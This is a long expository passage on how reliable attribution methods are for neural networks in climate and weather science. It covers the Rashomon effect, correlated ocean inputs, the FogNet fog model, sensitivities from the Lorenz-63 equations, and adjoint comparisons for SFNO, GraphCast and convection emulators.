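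The inputs do not have to be identical. If they have equal variance and a correlation of 0.99, the model with weights of 2 and 0 still explains 99.5% of the variance in the target. At a correlation of 0.5, it explains only 67%. When inputs are strongly correlated, as the temperatures of neighbouring ocean cells are, high accuracy is therefore weaker evidence that a network has learned the right function.

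### The Rashomon set

The statistician Leo Breiman described this situation in 2001 as the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, define the Rashomon set as all the models of a given type whose error is close to the lowest achievable:

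$$\mathcal{R}_\varepsilon = \{\, f \in \mathcal{F} : L(f) \le L^{*} + \varepsilon \,\}$$

Here 𝓕 is the collection of possible models, L(f) is the error of model f on held-out data, L* is the lowest error in the collection, and ε is the tolerance. In the example with two equal inputs, every model whose weights sum to 2 belongs to the set, even if ε = 0.

Nobody can list the whole set for a neural network, so researchers train many networks and keep the accurate ones. Apicella and colleagues trained pools of 100 networks on five classification datasets. The networks in each pool differed only in their starting weights, the order of their training examples, or which units were randomly switched off during training by a technique called dropout. Using four attribution methods, including integrated gradients and LRP, they then compared pairs of networks that predicted the same class for the same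 example and measured how many of the highest-scoring inputs the two attribution maps shared.

On the three tabular datasets, networks with different starting weights generally shared the fewest inputs. The pools differed less on the two image datasets, but those networks also had a different architecture, so the reason is unclear. A larger Rashomon set did not necessarily mean more disagreement between maps. A researcher who only reshuffles the training examples may therefore underestimate how much the maps can vary.

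### An ocean with stronger and stronger correlations

Krell and colleagues measured the effect of correlation on attribution maps with the invented climate of Mamalakis and colleagues, where the target is a sum of separate functions of each ocean cell's temperature. They started with the correlations between 460 ocean cells in observed sea surface temperatures. In nine steps, they mixed this matrix with one that contained only ones, which represents an ocean where all cells warm and cool together:

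$$\Sigma_i = (1 - w_i)\,\Sigma_{i-1} + w_i\,\Sigma_{\mathrm{ones}}$$

The weight w rises from 0.1 to 0.9, and each step starts from the result of the previous one. By this formula, two initially uncorrelated cells reach a correlation of 0.1 after the first step, 0.70 after the fourth, 0.94 after the sixth and 0.9996 after the ninth. The last few datasets therefore describe an ocean far more uniform than the real one. The procedure also weakens negative correlations and eventually makes them positive. A correlation of −0.5 becomes −0.35 after one step and 0.24 after three. Krell and colleagues acknowledge that some relationships weaken, but they checked that the correlations became stronger overall in absolute value.

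For each of the nine matrices, the researchers generated datasets of 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 and one million temperature maps. They held back 10% of each dataset for validation and trained ten networks on the rest, differing only in their random starting weights. All 360 networks had the same six hidden layers as in the original benchmark.

They then explained 100 training maps and 100 validation maps with the gradient, input times gradient and SHAP. They left out integrated gradients because it had performed almost identically to input times gradient on the original benchmark. The gradient served only as a sanity check, and it again matched the true contributions much less closely than the other two methods. SHAP needed 10,000 evaluations of the network for each map. With 1,000 or 5,000, its scores changed between runs on the same network.

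For every map, Krell and colleagues calculated the correlation between the attributions and the true contributions, and the correlation between the attributions of different networks. They present the results as distributions because an average would hide individual maps with low correlations.

With 1,000 samples, stronger correlation between the cells did not make the attribution maps worse on average. Agreement with the true contributions improved at first, probably because the more uniform ocean made the prediction task easier. But the spread around the average widened with each step, sharply at the sixth. In the four most strongly correlated datasets, a typical map was closer to the truth than in the weakly correlated ones, but very poor maps were also more common. Agreement between networks became more variable in much the same way. Each matrix also had its own randomly generated target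 function, so differences between the functions may explain some of the change between steps.

Average agreement rose with the number of samples, and with one million samples both input times gradient and SHAP came close to the true contributions at every level of correlation. This is probably because a larger dataset contains more of the occasional samples in which correlated cells differ, and those samples show which cell matters. Apicella and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Poiret and colleagues that also found more stable explanations with more training data.

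A thousand monthly maps cover about 83 years, roughly the length of a good observational record, whereas a million would cover about 83,000 years. Simulations can supply more maps, but the network that predicted global temperature in the baseline experiment still had only about 17,600 annual maps to learn from, many of them from consecutive years.

### Different networks or less faithful methods

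The wider spread has two possible causes. The networks may have learned different functions, in which case faithful attribution maps should differ too. Or correlation may make the attribution methods less faithful, so that the maps would be wrong even for a network that had learned the correct function. Krell and colleagues conclude that differences between the networks were the main cause.

The results with one million samples are good evidence for this. The maps were nearly correct even in the most correlated datasets. If strong correlation alone made the methods unfaithful, those maps should have been poor however much data the networks had.

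Krell and colleagues also used two measures of faithfulness that do not require the true contributions. For the first, they set 50 randomly chosen cells to zero and recorded the change in the network's output. They repeated this 30 times to see how closely the changes followed the sum of the cells' attributions. For the second, they changed one cell at a time. As the correlations between inputs strengthened, both scores rose slightly and then stayed roughly level. SHAP scored lower than input times gradient and varied more.

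These scores support the claim that the maps described the networks, but they depend on off-distribution inputs. In the example with two equal inputs, setting the first input to zero lowers the output of the model with weights 5 and −3 by 15, as its attribution implies. But the resulting input, (0, 3), could never occur. The attribution is faithful to the function the model computes over all inputs, including those that cannot occur, but on the inputs that do occur, this model gives the same outputs as the one with weights 1 and 1.

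The third piece of evidence comes from superpixels, groups of neighbouring cells that receive one joint attribution. Krell and colleagues calculated SHAP scores for superpixels both by treating each superpixel as a single input and by adding up the scores of its individual cells. The results were almost identical. If correlation between neighbours had distorted the scores of individual cells, they argue, the two results should have differed.

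This test is weak on their benchmark. When the output is a sum of separate functions, one per input, a group's Shapley value always equals the sum of its members' values, even if the inputs are correlated. The two calculations can differ only if inputs interact. For example, suppose the output is x₁x₂x₃, all three inputs equal 1, and the baseline is zero. Each input then has a Shapley value of one third, so x₁ and x₂ together get two thirds. If x₁ and x₂ are treated as one group, the group and x₃ get one half each. A network that closely approximates a sum has few interactions for the test to detect. Krell and colleagues caution that their results may depend on the additive form of the target function.

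Researchers can also measure how much of the variation comes from randomness in the explanation procedure. *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* (2025) did this for networks trained on data from online courses. The importance of the inputs varied widely across five networks trained with different random seeds. It varied much less when the explanation procedure was run with five different seeds, and hardly at all for two of the courses. This rules out random noise in the procedure as the main source of variation, but the procedure could still make the same error every time.

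A researcher could test the first cause without any attribution method by changing one cell in a map, leaving its neighbours unchanged, and checking whether the ten networks' predictions still agree. The three models with two inputs agree at (3, 3) but return 5, 6 and 9 at (3, 2), so they must have learned different functions.

### Retraining as a warning sign

Scientists can't compare a map with the true contributions on real data, but they can train a network several times if they have enough computing power. Krell and colleagues found a roughly linear relationship between the agreement among the ten networks' maps and the maps' agreement with the truth. They suggest that scientists can treat disagreement between retrained networks as a warning not to draw conclusions about the Earth from a single map, though they say other datasets and architectures still need testing.

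Maps can also disagree simply because the networks were poorly trained. Krell, Kamangir and colleagues (2024), in *Using Grouped Features to Improve Explainable AI Results for Atmospheric AI Models*, report an early version of the experiment with three networks and 40 samples, in which every pair of cells had the same correlation. With uncorrelated cells, the networks predicted poorly and their maps were inconsistent. With highly correlated cells, the networks were accurate, but their maps were still inconsistent. Researchers therefore have to check accuracy first. If the networks are accurate and their maps still disagree, the data probably allow several solutions.

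Agreement among retrained models is harder to interpret. Suppose the true target is 2x₁, and x₂ has no effect but always equals x₁. Ordinary training from small starting weights will give both inputs a weight near 1 every time. When both inputs equal 3 and the baseline is zero, ten retrained models would all give attributions close to (3, 3), while the true contributions are 6 and 0. The models agree because they share a training procedure that spreads weight evenly over equal inputs. Varying the architecture or the penalty on large weights, as well as the random seed, would make the check more demanding.

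Maps that disagree can be averaged. For the three models in the table, the average attributions are 8 and −2. Because integrated gradients is linear, these are the correct attributions for a model that averages the three predictions. But the averages don't show that the first input's score ranged from 3 to 15, or that the second input's score was positive in one model, zero in another and negative in the third. Apicella and colleagues recommend reporting the variation along with any average, for example as a standard deviation or as the share of networks in which an input is among the highest-scoring. They also advise treating cases with a lot of disagreement as uncertain instead of presenting a single explanation.

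The compute needed for repeated training limits how widely scientists can use the check. They can train a small climate network ten times, but may not have the compute to do the same with a global weather model. Fine-tuning one pretrained model ten times would take less compute, but all ten copies would start from the same weights, so they might agree more than independently trained networks would.

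### What superpixels gain and hide

In the example with two equal inputs, the individual attributions varied widely but their sum was always 6. Superpixels use the same effect by scoring neighbouring cells together. If networks differ mainly in which of several neighbouring cells they rely on, the joint score should vary less than the individual scores.

Krell and colleagues tested superpixels from 1 × 1 to 8 × 8 cells, using only four of the ten networks because SHAP took so much computation. Agreement with the true contributions rose substantially from single cells to 2 × 2 superpixels, and tended to rise more when correlations were stronger. Agreement between the networks improved similarly. Much of the disagreement was therefore about which cell within a small neighbourhood got the credit. The researchers recommend small superpixels, such as 2 × 2 or 3 × 3, for finding out what networks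 have learned in common.

The gain comes with a loss of detail. A cell in this benchmark spans about 10 degrees, so a 2 × 2 superpixel is more than 2,000 kilometres wide at the equator, too wide to show whether a network relied on water near a coast or far out at sea. On a finer grid, superpixels with the same number of cells would cover less area, but neighbouring cells would also be more strongly correlated, so each superpixel might need more cells.

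Superpixels can also hide real effects with opposite signs. Suppose a network predicts storms from the temperature difference between two neighbouring cells, x₁ − x₂, such as the difference across an ocean front. If the anomalies are 3 and 2, the attributions are 3 and −2, and the superpixel gets a score of 1. If both anomalies are 3, the score is zero, and the area looks irrelevant even though the network depends entirely on it. When the anomalies are equal, a network with weights of 1 and 1 also gets the same score as one with weights of 5 and −3, so the score doesn't show which networks will fail when neighbouring cells stop warming together.

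Grouping cells into squares doesn't account for correlations between distant regions, which climate scientists call teleconnections. An El Niño event changes temperatures in several oceans at once, and a network could rely on any of them. A researcher could group distant cells by correlation instead, but would then have to choose how strongly two cells must correlate to belong together. Krell and colleagues warn that this threshold is subjective and can affect the results.

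### A fog model whose explanations reversed

The choice of groups had a much larger effect on FogNet, a network that predicts fog on the Texas coast. It estimates whether visibility at an airport in Port Aransas will fall below 6,400 metres in 24 hours' time. Its input has 384 channels, each a 32 × 32 map of one variable at one time and, for some variables, one height. The developers sorted the channels into five groups by physical meaning.

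In *Aggregation strategies to improve XAI for geoscience models*, Krell, Kamangir and colleagues (2023) measured how much the network's skill depended on different parts of this input. They mainly used permutation importance, which replaces an input's values with values from other cases and records how far the forecast skill drops. Unlike an attribution, which explains a single prediction, permutation importance describes the whole set of 2,229 test cases. They permuted superpixels within each channel, then whole channels, then whole groups. To compare the results, they added up the superpixel and channel scores within each group.

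| What the researchers permuted | Importance of the temperature and humidity profile | Importance of surface moisture, visibility and related variables |
|---|---|---|
| Superpixels within channels | Almost none | Highest of the five groups |
| Whole channels | Similar to the wind and turbulence groups | Highest of the five groups |
| Whole groups | Substantial, about 20% of the skill | Lowest of the five groups |

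FogNet's forecasts became considerably worse when the researchers permuted the whole temperature and humidity profile, or retrained the network without it. Someone who saw only the superpixel results might have removed the profile.

Krell and colleagues see the reversal as information about the scale of the patterns FogNet learned. The temperature at one height is of little use for predicting fog, but fog often forms when temperature increases with height, a pattern called an inversion. Permuting a small patch at one height leaves most of the temperature profile intact, whereas permuting the whole group destroys it. In their view, each way of grouping the inputs tests a different aspect of the network, so the results need not agree.

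This explanation is plausible but incomplete. A network that subtracted the temperature at one height from that at another would be highly sensitive to permuting either one alone. If the two temperatures have equal variance and a correlation of 0.95, permuting one changes the difference ten times as much, in mean squared terms, as permuting both together. So the low scores for small patches suggest that FogNet relies a little on each of many places and heights.

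Redundancy alone could also produce low scores. Suppose a network averages ten identical inputs. Permuting one input produces a hundredth of the squared error of permuting all ten together, so the ten separate scores add up to only a tenth of the joint score, even though the network has learned no large-scale pattern. The FogNet results cannot fully separate redundancy from the learning of large-scale patterns.

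The attribution method also affected the comparison. SHAP scores must add up to a fixed total, but permutation scores need not. With the same five groups, the surface moisture group had the lowest permutation importance but the largest SHAP contribution towards fog in cases where the network predicted fog. An input can have a large effect on the output but a small effect on skill if it contributes to both correct forecasts and false alarms. Random variation mattered too. Three repetitions of the superpixel analysis, which took 80 hours each, ranked the channels fairly consistently but distributed the importance differently among the superpixels.

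When the researchers retrained FogNet without each group in turn, the five groups were nearly equally important. A retrained network can partly replace the missing variables with correlated ones, so this test measures how well a network can predict without a group, not how much the original FogNet relied on it.

### Faithful to the network, misleading about the Earth

Suppose that warm water in one part of the ocean, A, brings rain to a region, and that another part, B, warms whenever A does but has no effect on the rain. A network that relies only on B can predict the rain as accurately as one that relies on A. A faithful attribution map of the network that relies on B would highlight B. That map would suit an engineer who wants to know what the network will do if the satellite data for B are missing, but it would mislead a climate scientist who took it as evidence of what causes the rain.

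Krell and colleagues cite a similar distinction by Flora and colleagues, who wrote a 2024 tutorial on explaining machine learning models in atmospheric science. An explanation that holds for only one member of the Rashomon set can help debug that member, but it may be misleading about the real world if other members have different explanations.

The difference between the networks could also matter in practice as the climate changes. If A and B stopped warming together, the network that relied on B would forecast rainfall poorly, and no one could have predicted this from its past accuracy. Separate attributions for the two regions are more useful here than a joint score, because they show which network relies on B.

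Even if every accurate network highlighted the same region, that region might not be the cause. The inputs may leave out the true driver, such as a wind pattern that both warms the water and brings the rain, forcing every network to rely on the water as a substitute. A scientist could test the water off Japan that appeared to help predict temperatures in Central America by retraining the network several times with that region, then without it. If the forecasts stayed equally good, the region would be replaceable. If they became worse, the region would contain information that the other inputs lack, but it still might not be the cause.

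## Explanations of AI weather models compared with known physics

Retraining can reveal that equally accurate networks give different explanations, but it can't show which network comes closest to the real process. If scientists know a system's equations, they can calculate how its future should respond to a change in each variable and compare a network with the result. Higgs and colleagues did this for the Lorenz-63 system, three equations that the meteorologist Edward Lorenz published in 1963 and that are now a textbook example of chaos. Other researchers have compared AI weather models with conventional ones, which is harder because the conventional models are themselves approximations.

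### Exact sensitivities from the Lorenz equations

Lorenz obtained his equations by drastically simplifying the flow of a fluid heated from below. Three variables describe its state, and the equations give the rate at which each one changes:

$$\begin{aligned}
\frac{dx}{dt} &= 10\,(y - x)\\
\frac{dy}{dt} &= x\,(28 - z) - y\\
\frac{dz}{dt} &= xy - \tfrac{8}{3}z
\end{aligned}$$

The states trace a butterfly shape, called the attractor, when plotted in three dimensions. The system circles in one lobe for a while and then crosses to the other through a corridor where x and y are close to zero. Two nearly identical states usually stay together inside a lobe but can soon end up in different lobes if they are in the corridor.

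Higgs and colleagues trained an emulator, a network that receives x, y and z and predicts their values 0.25 time units later. A numerical solver takes 25 steps to cover that interval. The network has three hidden layers of 128, 64 and 64 ReLU units, and it explained 99.99% of the variance in the test data (R² = 0.9999).

The true sensitivities come from the equations alone. Suppose the starting state changes by small amounts δx, δy and δz. Putting the changed state into the equations and dropping products of two small changes gives equations for how the changes evolve:

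$$\begin{aligned}
\frac{d\,\delta x}{dt} &= 10\,(\delta y - \delta x)\\
\frac{d\,\delta y}{dt} &= (28 - z)\,\delta x - \delta y - x\,\delta z\\
\frac{d\,\delta z}{dt} &= y\,\delta x + x\,\delta y - \tfrac{8}{3}\,\delta z
\end{aligned}$$

This is the tangent-linear model. It is linear in the small changes, but its coefficients depend on x, y and z, which vary along the original trajectory. To find the sensitivities to x, a researcher starts with a change of 1 in x and 0 in the other two, and runs the tangent-linear model for 25 steps. The three final values are the sensitivities of the outputs to x. Repeating this for y and z gives a 3×3 matrix M, where Mⱼᵢ is the sensitivity of output j to input i.

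In the corridor, where x and y are near zero, the equations imply that a change in z hardly affects the other two variables, because the term −x δz nearly vanishes, while a change in y strongly affects x. The network's gradients matched this pattern. The most important input there was y, followed by x, and z mattered comparatively little.

For models with millions of variables, forecasters compute sensitivities with the adjoint, the transpose of the tangent-linear model. Like backpropagation in a neural network, the adjoint starts from one forecast quantity, such as the wind over a region, and computes that quantity's sensitivity to every starting variable in a single run.

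### A reference for each family of methods

The matrix M would be an unfair standard for integrated gradients, because even a perfect attribution differs from a sensitivity. Higgs and colleagues therefore replaced the network's gradient with M in the formula for each family of methods.

| Family | Methods | Physical reference |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | Gradient | M at the current state |
| Attribution with a built-in baseline | Input times gradient, three LRP rules | M at the current state, times the state |
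| Attribution with a chosen baseline | Integrated gradients, exact Shapley values | M averaged along the line from the baseline, times the distance from the baseline |

For input i and output j, the reference for integrated gradients is

$$(x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 M_{ji}\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)\,d\alpha$$

Suppose an input has a value of 4 and a baseline of 1, and the matching entry of M is 2 at the current state but averages 1.5 along the line. The three references are then 2, 8 and 4.5, and all of them follow correctly from the same physics.

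The researchers computed all nine input–output scores at 500 states for seven methods and the three physical references, then correlated the results. The methods formed three clusters that matched the families in the table, and each reference fell into the cluster it was designed for. Gradient scores had almost no correlation with scores from the methods with a built-in baseline (−0.08 to 0.02). Ignoring signs raised the correlation to as much as 0.35, so maps that show only importance, without sign, make the families look more alike than they are.

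The sizes of the scores correlated at 0.86 to 0.99 with the matched reference, but only 0.19 to 0.33 with a mismatched one. The alpha-1-beta-0 rule of LRP agreed less well with its reference. Its correlation with input times gradient was 0.68, compared with 0.95 for the epsilon rule and for the gamma rule, which strengthens positive signals without dropping negative ones. The researchers applied alpha-1-beta-0 in only one layer and the epsilon rule in the rest, so changing the rule in one layer was enough to make the scores differ from those of the other LRP rules.

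The signs of the scores distinguished the references less clearly. They agreed with the matched reference in 90% to 100% of cases and with a mismatched one in 65% to 76%, where guessing would give about 50%. Higgs and colleagues explain the agreement with mismatched references by saying that the Lorenz equations fix the sign of each sensitivity and that all three references share it. This cannot be the whole explanation, because multiplying a sensitivity by a negative state value reverses its sign.

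These numbers can help scientists interpret a low correlation. A scientist who compared integrated gradients with an ordinary adjoint and found a correlation of 0.3 might conclude that the network had learned the wrong physics, when the difference between the two formulas alone could explain the result. But a high score against the matched reference does not show that a method suits the scientist's question. The method and its reference share a formula, so the score mainly measures how closely the network's gradients resemble the true ones. The low score of the alpha-1-beta-0 rule likewise shows that the rule computes something other than input times gradient, and nobody has derived a physical reference for what it does compute.

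Higgs and colleagues call Lorenz-63 a best case. With three inputs, exact Shapley values need only eight combinations of present and missing inputs, and M has only nine entries. The equations are also exact, whereas the tangent-linear version of a weather model approximates a model that is itself approximate. For the atmosphere, a reference for integrated gradients would be especially hard to build. It would need sensitivities at every point on the line from the baseline to the input, so the weather model would have to start from states that may never occur.

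### Where the forecasts were best

At each state, Higgs and colleagues used the angle between a method's result and its reference to measure their disagreement. They compared this angle with the ratio of the largest to the smallest stretching factor in M, which measures how unevenly the system stretches small changes. The ratio is high in the corridor between the lobes and lower inside them.

For six of the seven methods, disagreement with the matched reference fell as the ratio rose, with rank correlations between −0.46 and −0.80. Alpha-1-beta-0 was again the exception. Forecast errors, by contrast, grew with the ratio. The explanations therefore agreed least with the physics inside the lobes, where the forecasts were best.

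The researchers start their explanation with how fast errors grow. In the corridor, small differences in the starting state grow quickly, so a network with the wrong sensitivities would make large errors and training would correct them. Inside a lobe, differences grow slowly, so such a network can still forecast well.

A network can predict a function's values accurately and still get its slope wrong. Suppose the true function is f(x) and the network computes f(x) + 0.01 sin(100x). Its predictions are never off by more than 0.01, but its slope can be off by 1. If the true slope is 10, this error hardly matters. If the true slope is 0.5, the network's slope can have the wrong sign.

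The example also suggests a simpler cause for part of the trend. An error of fixed size in the gradient changes its direction more where the true gradient is small, and the measure of disagreement depends only on direction. In the Lorenz equations, any small cloud of states shrinks to about 3% of its volume over the forecast, wherever it starts. Where stretching is very uneven, the maximum stretching factor therefore tends to be large, and so do the sensitivities. The network's gradients may be about equally inaccurate everywhere, with the errors affecting the measure mainly in the lobes.

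The link between stretching and forecast error was also weak (rank correlation 0.23), and all the results come from one small network that was very accurate throughout. They still show that a scientist cannot use local forecast accuracy to decide which explanations to trust, but not that better forecasts generally come with worse explanations.

### Impossible states on the path

Higgs and colleagues used the mean state as the baseline for integrated gradients, but the Lorenz system never visits that state. Because the two lobes mirror each other, x and y average zero over a long run. If both were exactly zero, the equations would keep them there while z declined towards zero, and the system would never circle either lobe again. The integrated gradients path therefore starts at an off-distribution input, and the points after it need not lie on the attractor either.

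The problem remains even when the baseline is a real state. Suppose two bodies of air, one at 0°C and the other at 30°C, each hold as much water vapour as they can. Halfway along the straight line between them, the temperature is 15°C and the vapour pressure is the average of the two. Because the amount of vapour that air can hold rises steeply with temperature, this average is about 140% of the limit at 15°C. In the atmosphere, the excess would condense into cloud long before that point. Training on real weather does not push a network toward a sensible response to such air, yet integrated gradients gives the network's gradient there the same weight as any other.

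For this problem, Higgs and colleagues cite *From Baselines to Transport Geodesics*, in which Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) treat the choice of path as the main ambiguity in attribution. They prove that, under a set of axioms, there is only one way to divide the change in the output among the inputs once the path is fixed, so only the path and its endpoints are left to choose. Integrated gradients applies this same rule to a straight line.

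Zhang and colleagues choose the path with a generative model, which learns to transform samples from a simple reference distribution, such as random noise, into realistic images. They run the model backwards from a photograph to find a starting point, then forwards again, adding up gradients on the way. Their ideal transformation moves the samples with the least total squared speed. In that case, each image travels in a straight line, and the method becomes integrated gradients with a separate baseline for every image.

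They tested the method on photographs of birds, everyday objects and faces, and measured several things:

- **Stability:** A second round of training made the paths more direct. The rank correlation between attribution maps from models trained with different random seeds rose from 0.66 to 0.88.
- **Deletion:** On small photographs of objects, the average score for removing high-scoring pixels was 0.46, compared with 0.67 for ordinary integrated gradients (lower is better). The standard deviations were close to 1.
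- **Line or learned path:** When both had the same endpoints, the straight line did slightly better at deleting pixels and the learned path slightly better at inserting them.

The last comparison suggests that any advantage came more from the new baseline than from the shape of the path. The experiments did not measure how much off-distribution gradients distort an attribution, and they included no weather or climate data. Zhang and colleagues also do not claim that their paths stay among realistic images. The intermediate states lie between the reference distribution and the data, so they too may differ from the clean photographs used to train a classifier.

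Higgs and colleagues similarly conclude that, in geoscience, integrated gradients and SHAP are known to evaluate networks on inputs outside the training distribution, but nobody has measured how much this matters in a realistic model of the Earth system. They cite the synthetic experiments of Krell and colleagues as an early sign that the effect is significant. Those experiments are weak support, since Krell and colleagues concluded that the attribution maps varied mainly because the networks had learned different functions.

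In the Lorenz study, the physical reference for integrated gradients follows the same straight line through the same impossible states, where the equations still give definite answers. The sizes of the network's attributions correlated with this reference at 0.86 or better, so its gradients along the line cannot have been badly wrong overall. This evidence is only partial, because a line between two states of a three-variable system has far less room to stray from the training data than a line between two global weather states.

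Keeping the inputs close to real states can also change what an attribution method measures. In one variation, Higgs and colleagues filled in missing values for SHAP only from attractor states near the one they were explaining. The resulting pattern resembled the gradient's, because comparing a state with nearby states measures the effect of small changes, much as a sensitivity does.

### Cyclone Xynthia

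For full weather models, the available references are adjoints, which give sensitivities, so researchers have compared sensitivities rather than attributions. Baño-Medina, Sengupta and colleagues (2025), in *Are AI weather models learning atmospheric physics?*, studied Xynthia, a cyclone that struck western Europe in February 2010. Doyle and colleagues (2014) had used the adjoint of COAMPS, a physics-based model, to find which small changes in the weather would most have affected the winds over the Bay of Biscay 36 hours later. To answer the same question with the Spherical Fourier Neural Operator (SFNO), an AI model that forecasts six hours at a time, Baño-Medina and colleagues ran it for six steps and backpropagated from the average kinetic energy of the wind over the bay.

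The two sets of maps had very similar shapes. Both highlighted a filament of moist air about 40 kilometres wide, inside the atmospheric river that fed the storm. More moisture in the filament and less on either side would have strengthened the winds. Both also showed an S-shaped pattern of wind sensitivity west of Portugal. When the researchers lengthened the forecast from 24 to 48 hours, the sensitive areas in SFNO moved west, as expected if weather systems travel east.

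SFNO's sensitivities were smoother than those of COAMPS, had lower peaks, and included a signal high in the atmosphere for which the researchers knew no physical reason. SFNO also relied heavily on geopotential, which describes the height of pressure surfaces and is closely related to temperature and wind. COAMPS calculates geopotential from other variables, but SFNO receives it as a separate, correlated input, which can make the other variables look less important than they are in the atmosphere.

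The researchers then changed SFNO's starting state in the direction of the sensitivities, by amounts comparable to ordinary measurement errors. This raised the kinetic energy over the bay by up to 70 m²/s², and the opposite change lowered it by about as much. Moving the changes 20 degrees west barely affected the forecast. These tests confirm that the gradients describe SFNO, but they provide less evidence about the atmosphere, and the changes in air pressure were smaller than in the physics-based model.

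Baño-Medina and colleagues call the comparison "purely qualitative". The two models started from different estimates of the weather, used different variables and grids, and defined kinetic energy slightly differently, so no single number could separate errors in SFNO from differences in set-up. Xynthia was also in SFNO's training data, although the researchers consider its influence negligible because it made up only 0.01% of the samples. The result is good evidence that SFNO had learned realistic connections for Xynthia. Testing more storms, especially recent ones outside its training data, would make the evidence stronger.

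### An exact gradient and an implausible map

*Exploring the Use of Machine Learning Weather Models in Data Assimilation* (Tian, Holdaway and Kleist, 2024) reports a less favourable result for GraphCast, an AI model from Google DeepMind. Data assimilation combines observations with an earlier forecast to estimate the current weather. One widely used form, 4D-Var, passes the mismatch between forecast and observations backwards through an adjoint to calculate how to correct the starting state. If the sensitivities from the adjoint are wrong, 4D-Var makes corrections in the wrong places.

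Before looking at any maps, the researchers tested the calculation. They changed GraphCast's input slightly, ran the model again, and compared the change in the forecast with the tangent-linear prediction. For small changes, the ratio of their sizes approached 1. They also checked that the adjoint was the exact transpose of the tangent-linear model by computing the same quantity with each, and the results, 2679547284.519031 and 2679547284.519030, agreed to 15 digits. This second test alone would prove little about GraphCast, because a wrong matrix and its transpose would also pass it, so the first test is needed to check the gradients against the model's actual response.

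In MPAS-A, a conventional weather model, a small change made to the wind at the core of a jet stream had moved downstream six hours later. At 50 metres per second, air travels more than 1,000 kilometres in that time. GraphCast also showed a downstream response, but a strong response remained exactly where the change had been made.

Adjoint calculations trace a forecast value back to the earlier conditions that influenced it. In the physics-based model MPAS-A, the temperature at the chosen point was sensitive to a wave-like pattern of temperatures upstream. In GraphCast, it was sensitive to temperature only at the point itself. GraphCast's wind sensitivities had a realistic upstream pattern with some noise, but its humidity sensitivities were about ten times as strong as those of MPAS-A. NeuralGCM, which combines a conventional solver for air motion with neural networks for processes such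 as cloud formation, showed upstream patterns but also noise at several heights.

Part of the gap in humidity may come from the reference, the adjoint of MPAS-A. It covers only the air motions that its grid can resolve and leaves out convection and other small-scale processes, through which moisture strongly affects the weather. GraphCast's gradients include whatever the model has learned about these processes. Tian and colleagues chose some of their cases to limit this problem, but the tenfold gap in humidity is still weaker evidence than the response that stayed in place, which contradicts the fact that wind carries air along.

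Tian and colleagues published another comparison of the same models in 2026. According to Higgs and colleagues, the comparison confirmed that GraphCast's gradients were numerically exact and found the same three faults: the response at the original point, the missing upstream structure and the exaggerated role of moisture.

A physically implausible map can accurately show how a flawed network works. Suppose the temperature at a location in six hours will equal the current temperature upstream, u, and the location's current temperature, h, is usually close to u. A network that predicts h will often be nearly right. Its sensitivity is 1 to h and 0 to u, so a correct map shows a bright spot at the forecast location and nothing upstream. A meteorologist would be right to call this map unphysical, but the error is in the network, not the gradient. A smoother attribution method that spread some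 of the score upstream would make the map look more plausible and hide the network's error.

Higgs and colleagues describe a 2026 study in which Vonich and Hakim used GraphCast's gradients to adjust the starting states of its forecasts, which cut the errors after ten days by 86%. They see this as a way to expose biases in ERA5, the reconstruction of past weather that supplied those states. But the gradients show which changes would improve GraphCast's forecast, so some of the adjustments may compensate for errors in GraphCast rather than in ERA5.

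### Four emulators and a matched adjoint

In both the Xynthia and GraphCast comparisons, the AI model and its physical reference describe the atmosphere differently, which weakens the comparison. Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Sensitivity Fidelity Reveals Physical Dependencies Beyond Forecast Accuracy in Deep-Learning Earth-System Models* by using the same equations for the training data and the adjoint. They simulated convection in a two-dimensional layer of fluid heated from below. Lorenz had reduced this kind of flow to three variables, but their simulation represented temperature and velocity on a grid of 128 by 64 points.

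They trained four emulators of different designs on the same 50 simulations, with the same loss function, optimiser and learning schedule. On 20 other simulations, all four produced stable forecasts for 100 steps, with average errors below about 12%. For each emulator, the researchers then computed how the average temperature in a small region after 20 steps depended on the earlier temperatures and velocities, and compared the result with the adjoint's. They measured agreement by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical patterns and 0 for unrelated ones, and by the size of the error relative to the true sensitivities.

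| Emulator | Rank by forecast accuracy | Cosine similarity with the adjoint | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFactFormer-RB | 1 | about 0.8 | about 0.6 |
| Swin Transformer | 2 | about 0.3 | close to 2 |
| AFNO | 3 | about 0.5 | about 1.4 |
| FNO | 4 | about 0.3 | close to 2 |

The Swin Transformer was the second-best forecaster, but its sensitivities agreed with the adjoint no better than those of the worst forecaster. The adjoint showed a continuous band of sensitivity along the route by which warm fluid reached the region, whereas the Swin Transformer's map showed this band broken into patches of opposite sign. Three of the four emulators had relative errors above 1, so by that measure their maps matched the adjoint less closely than a map of zeros would.

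Chen and colleagues also established that the gradients accurately described how the emulators behaved. They changed the starting states by larger amounts and compared each emulator's actual response with the response its gradients predicted, and the two matched closely for all four emulators. Yet most of the emulators' responses differed clearly from those of the real simulation, by much more than nonlinear effects could explain. An emulator with poor sensitivities would therefore incorrectly predict how uncertainty in the starting state spreads through a forecast, even if a single forecast looked accurate.

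The likely reason is that training rewards correct states and constrains the sensitivities only indirectly. Chen and colleagues hypothesize that the emulators' design also matters, but they don't claim to have shown this, since the emulators may also have differed in size and in how training went. The emulator with the best forecasts also had the best sensitivities, so skill and physical realism can go together. Still, the experiment shows that ranking models by forecast error can't replace comparing their sensitivities. It is not known whether the gap is as large in operational weather models, because none of them has an adjoint matched in this way.

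### El Niño without an adjoint

Chen and colleagues then examined CTEFNet, a network that predicts El Niño up to 20 months ahead from a year of ocean and atmosphere data. No adjoint was available as a reference, so they looked for indirect evidence. They averaged the sensitivities over 11 El Niño events between 1980 and 2021 and kept only the grid points where the result was statistically significant. Leaving out single events, including the three strongest, did not change the main patterns. The gradients also correctly predicted how CTEFNet responded when the researchers altered sea temperatures and winds in three ocean regions.

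The patterns agreed with established theory. About nine months before an event, warmth in the eastern tropical Pacific and westerly winds over the Pacific raised the prediction. This is expected from the feedback in which warm water weakens the trade winds and weaker trade winds bring more warm water. Cooler water in the tropical North Atlantic also raised the prediction, which fits a known remote influence on the Pacific winds.

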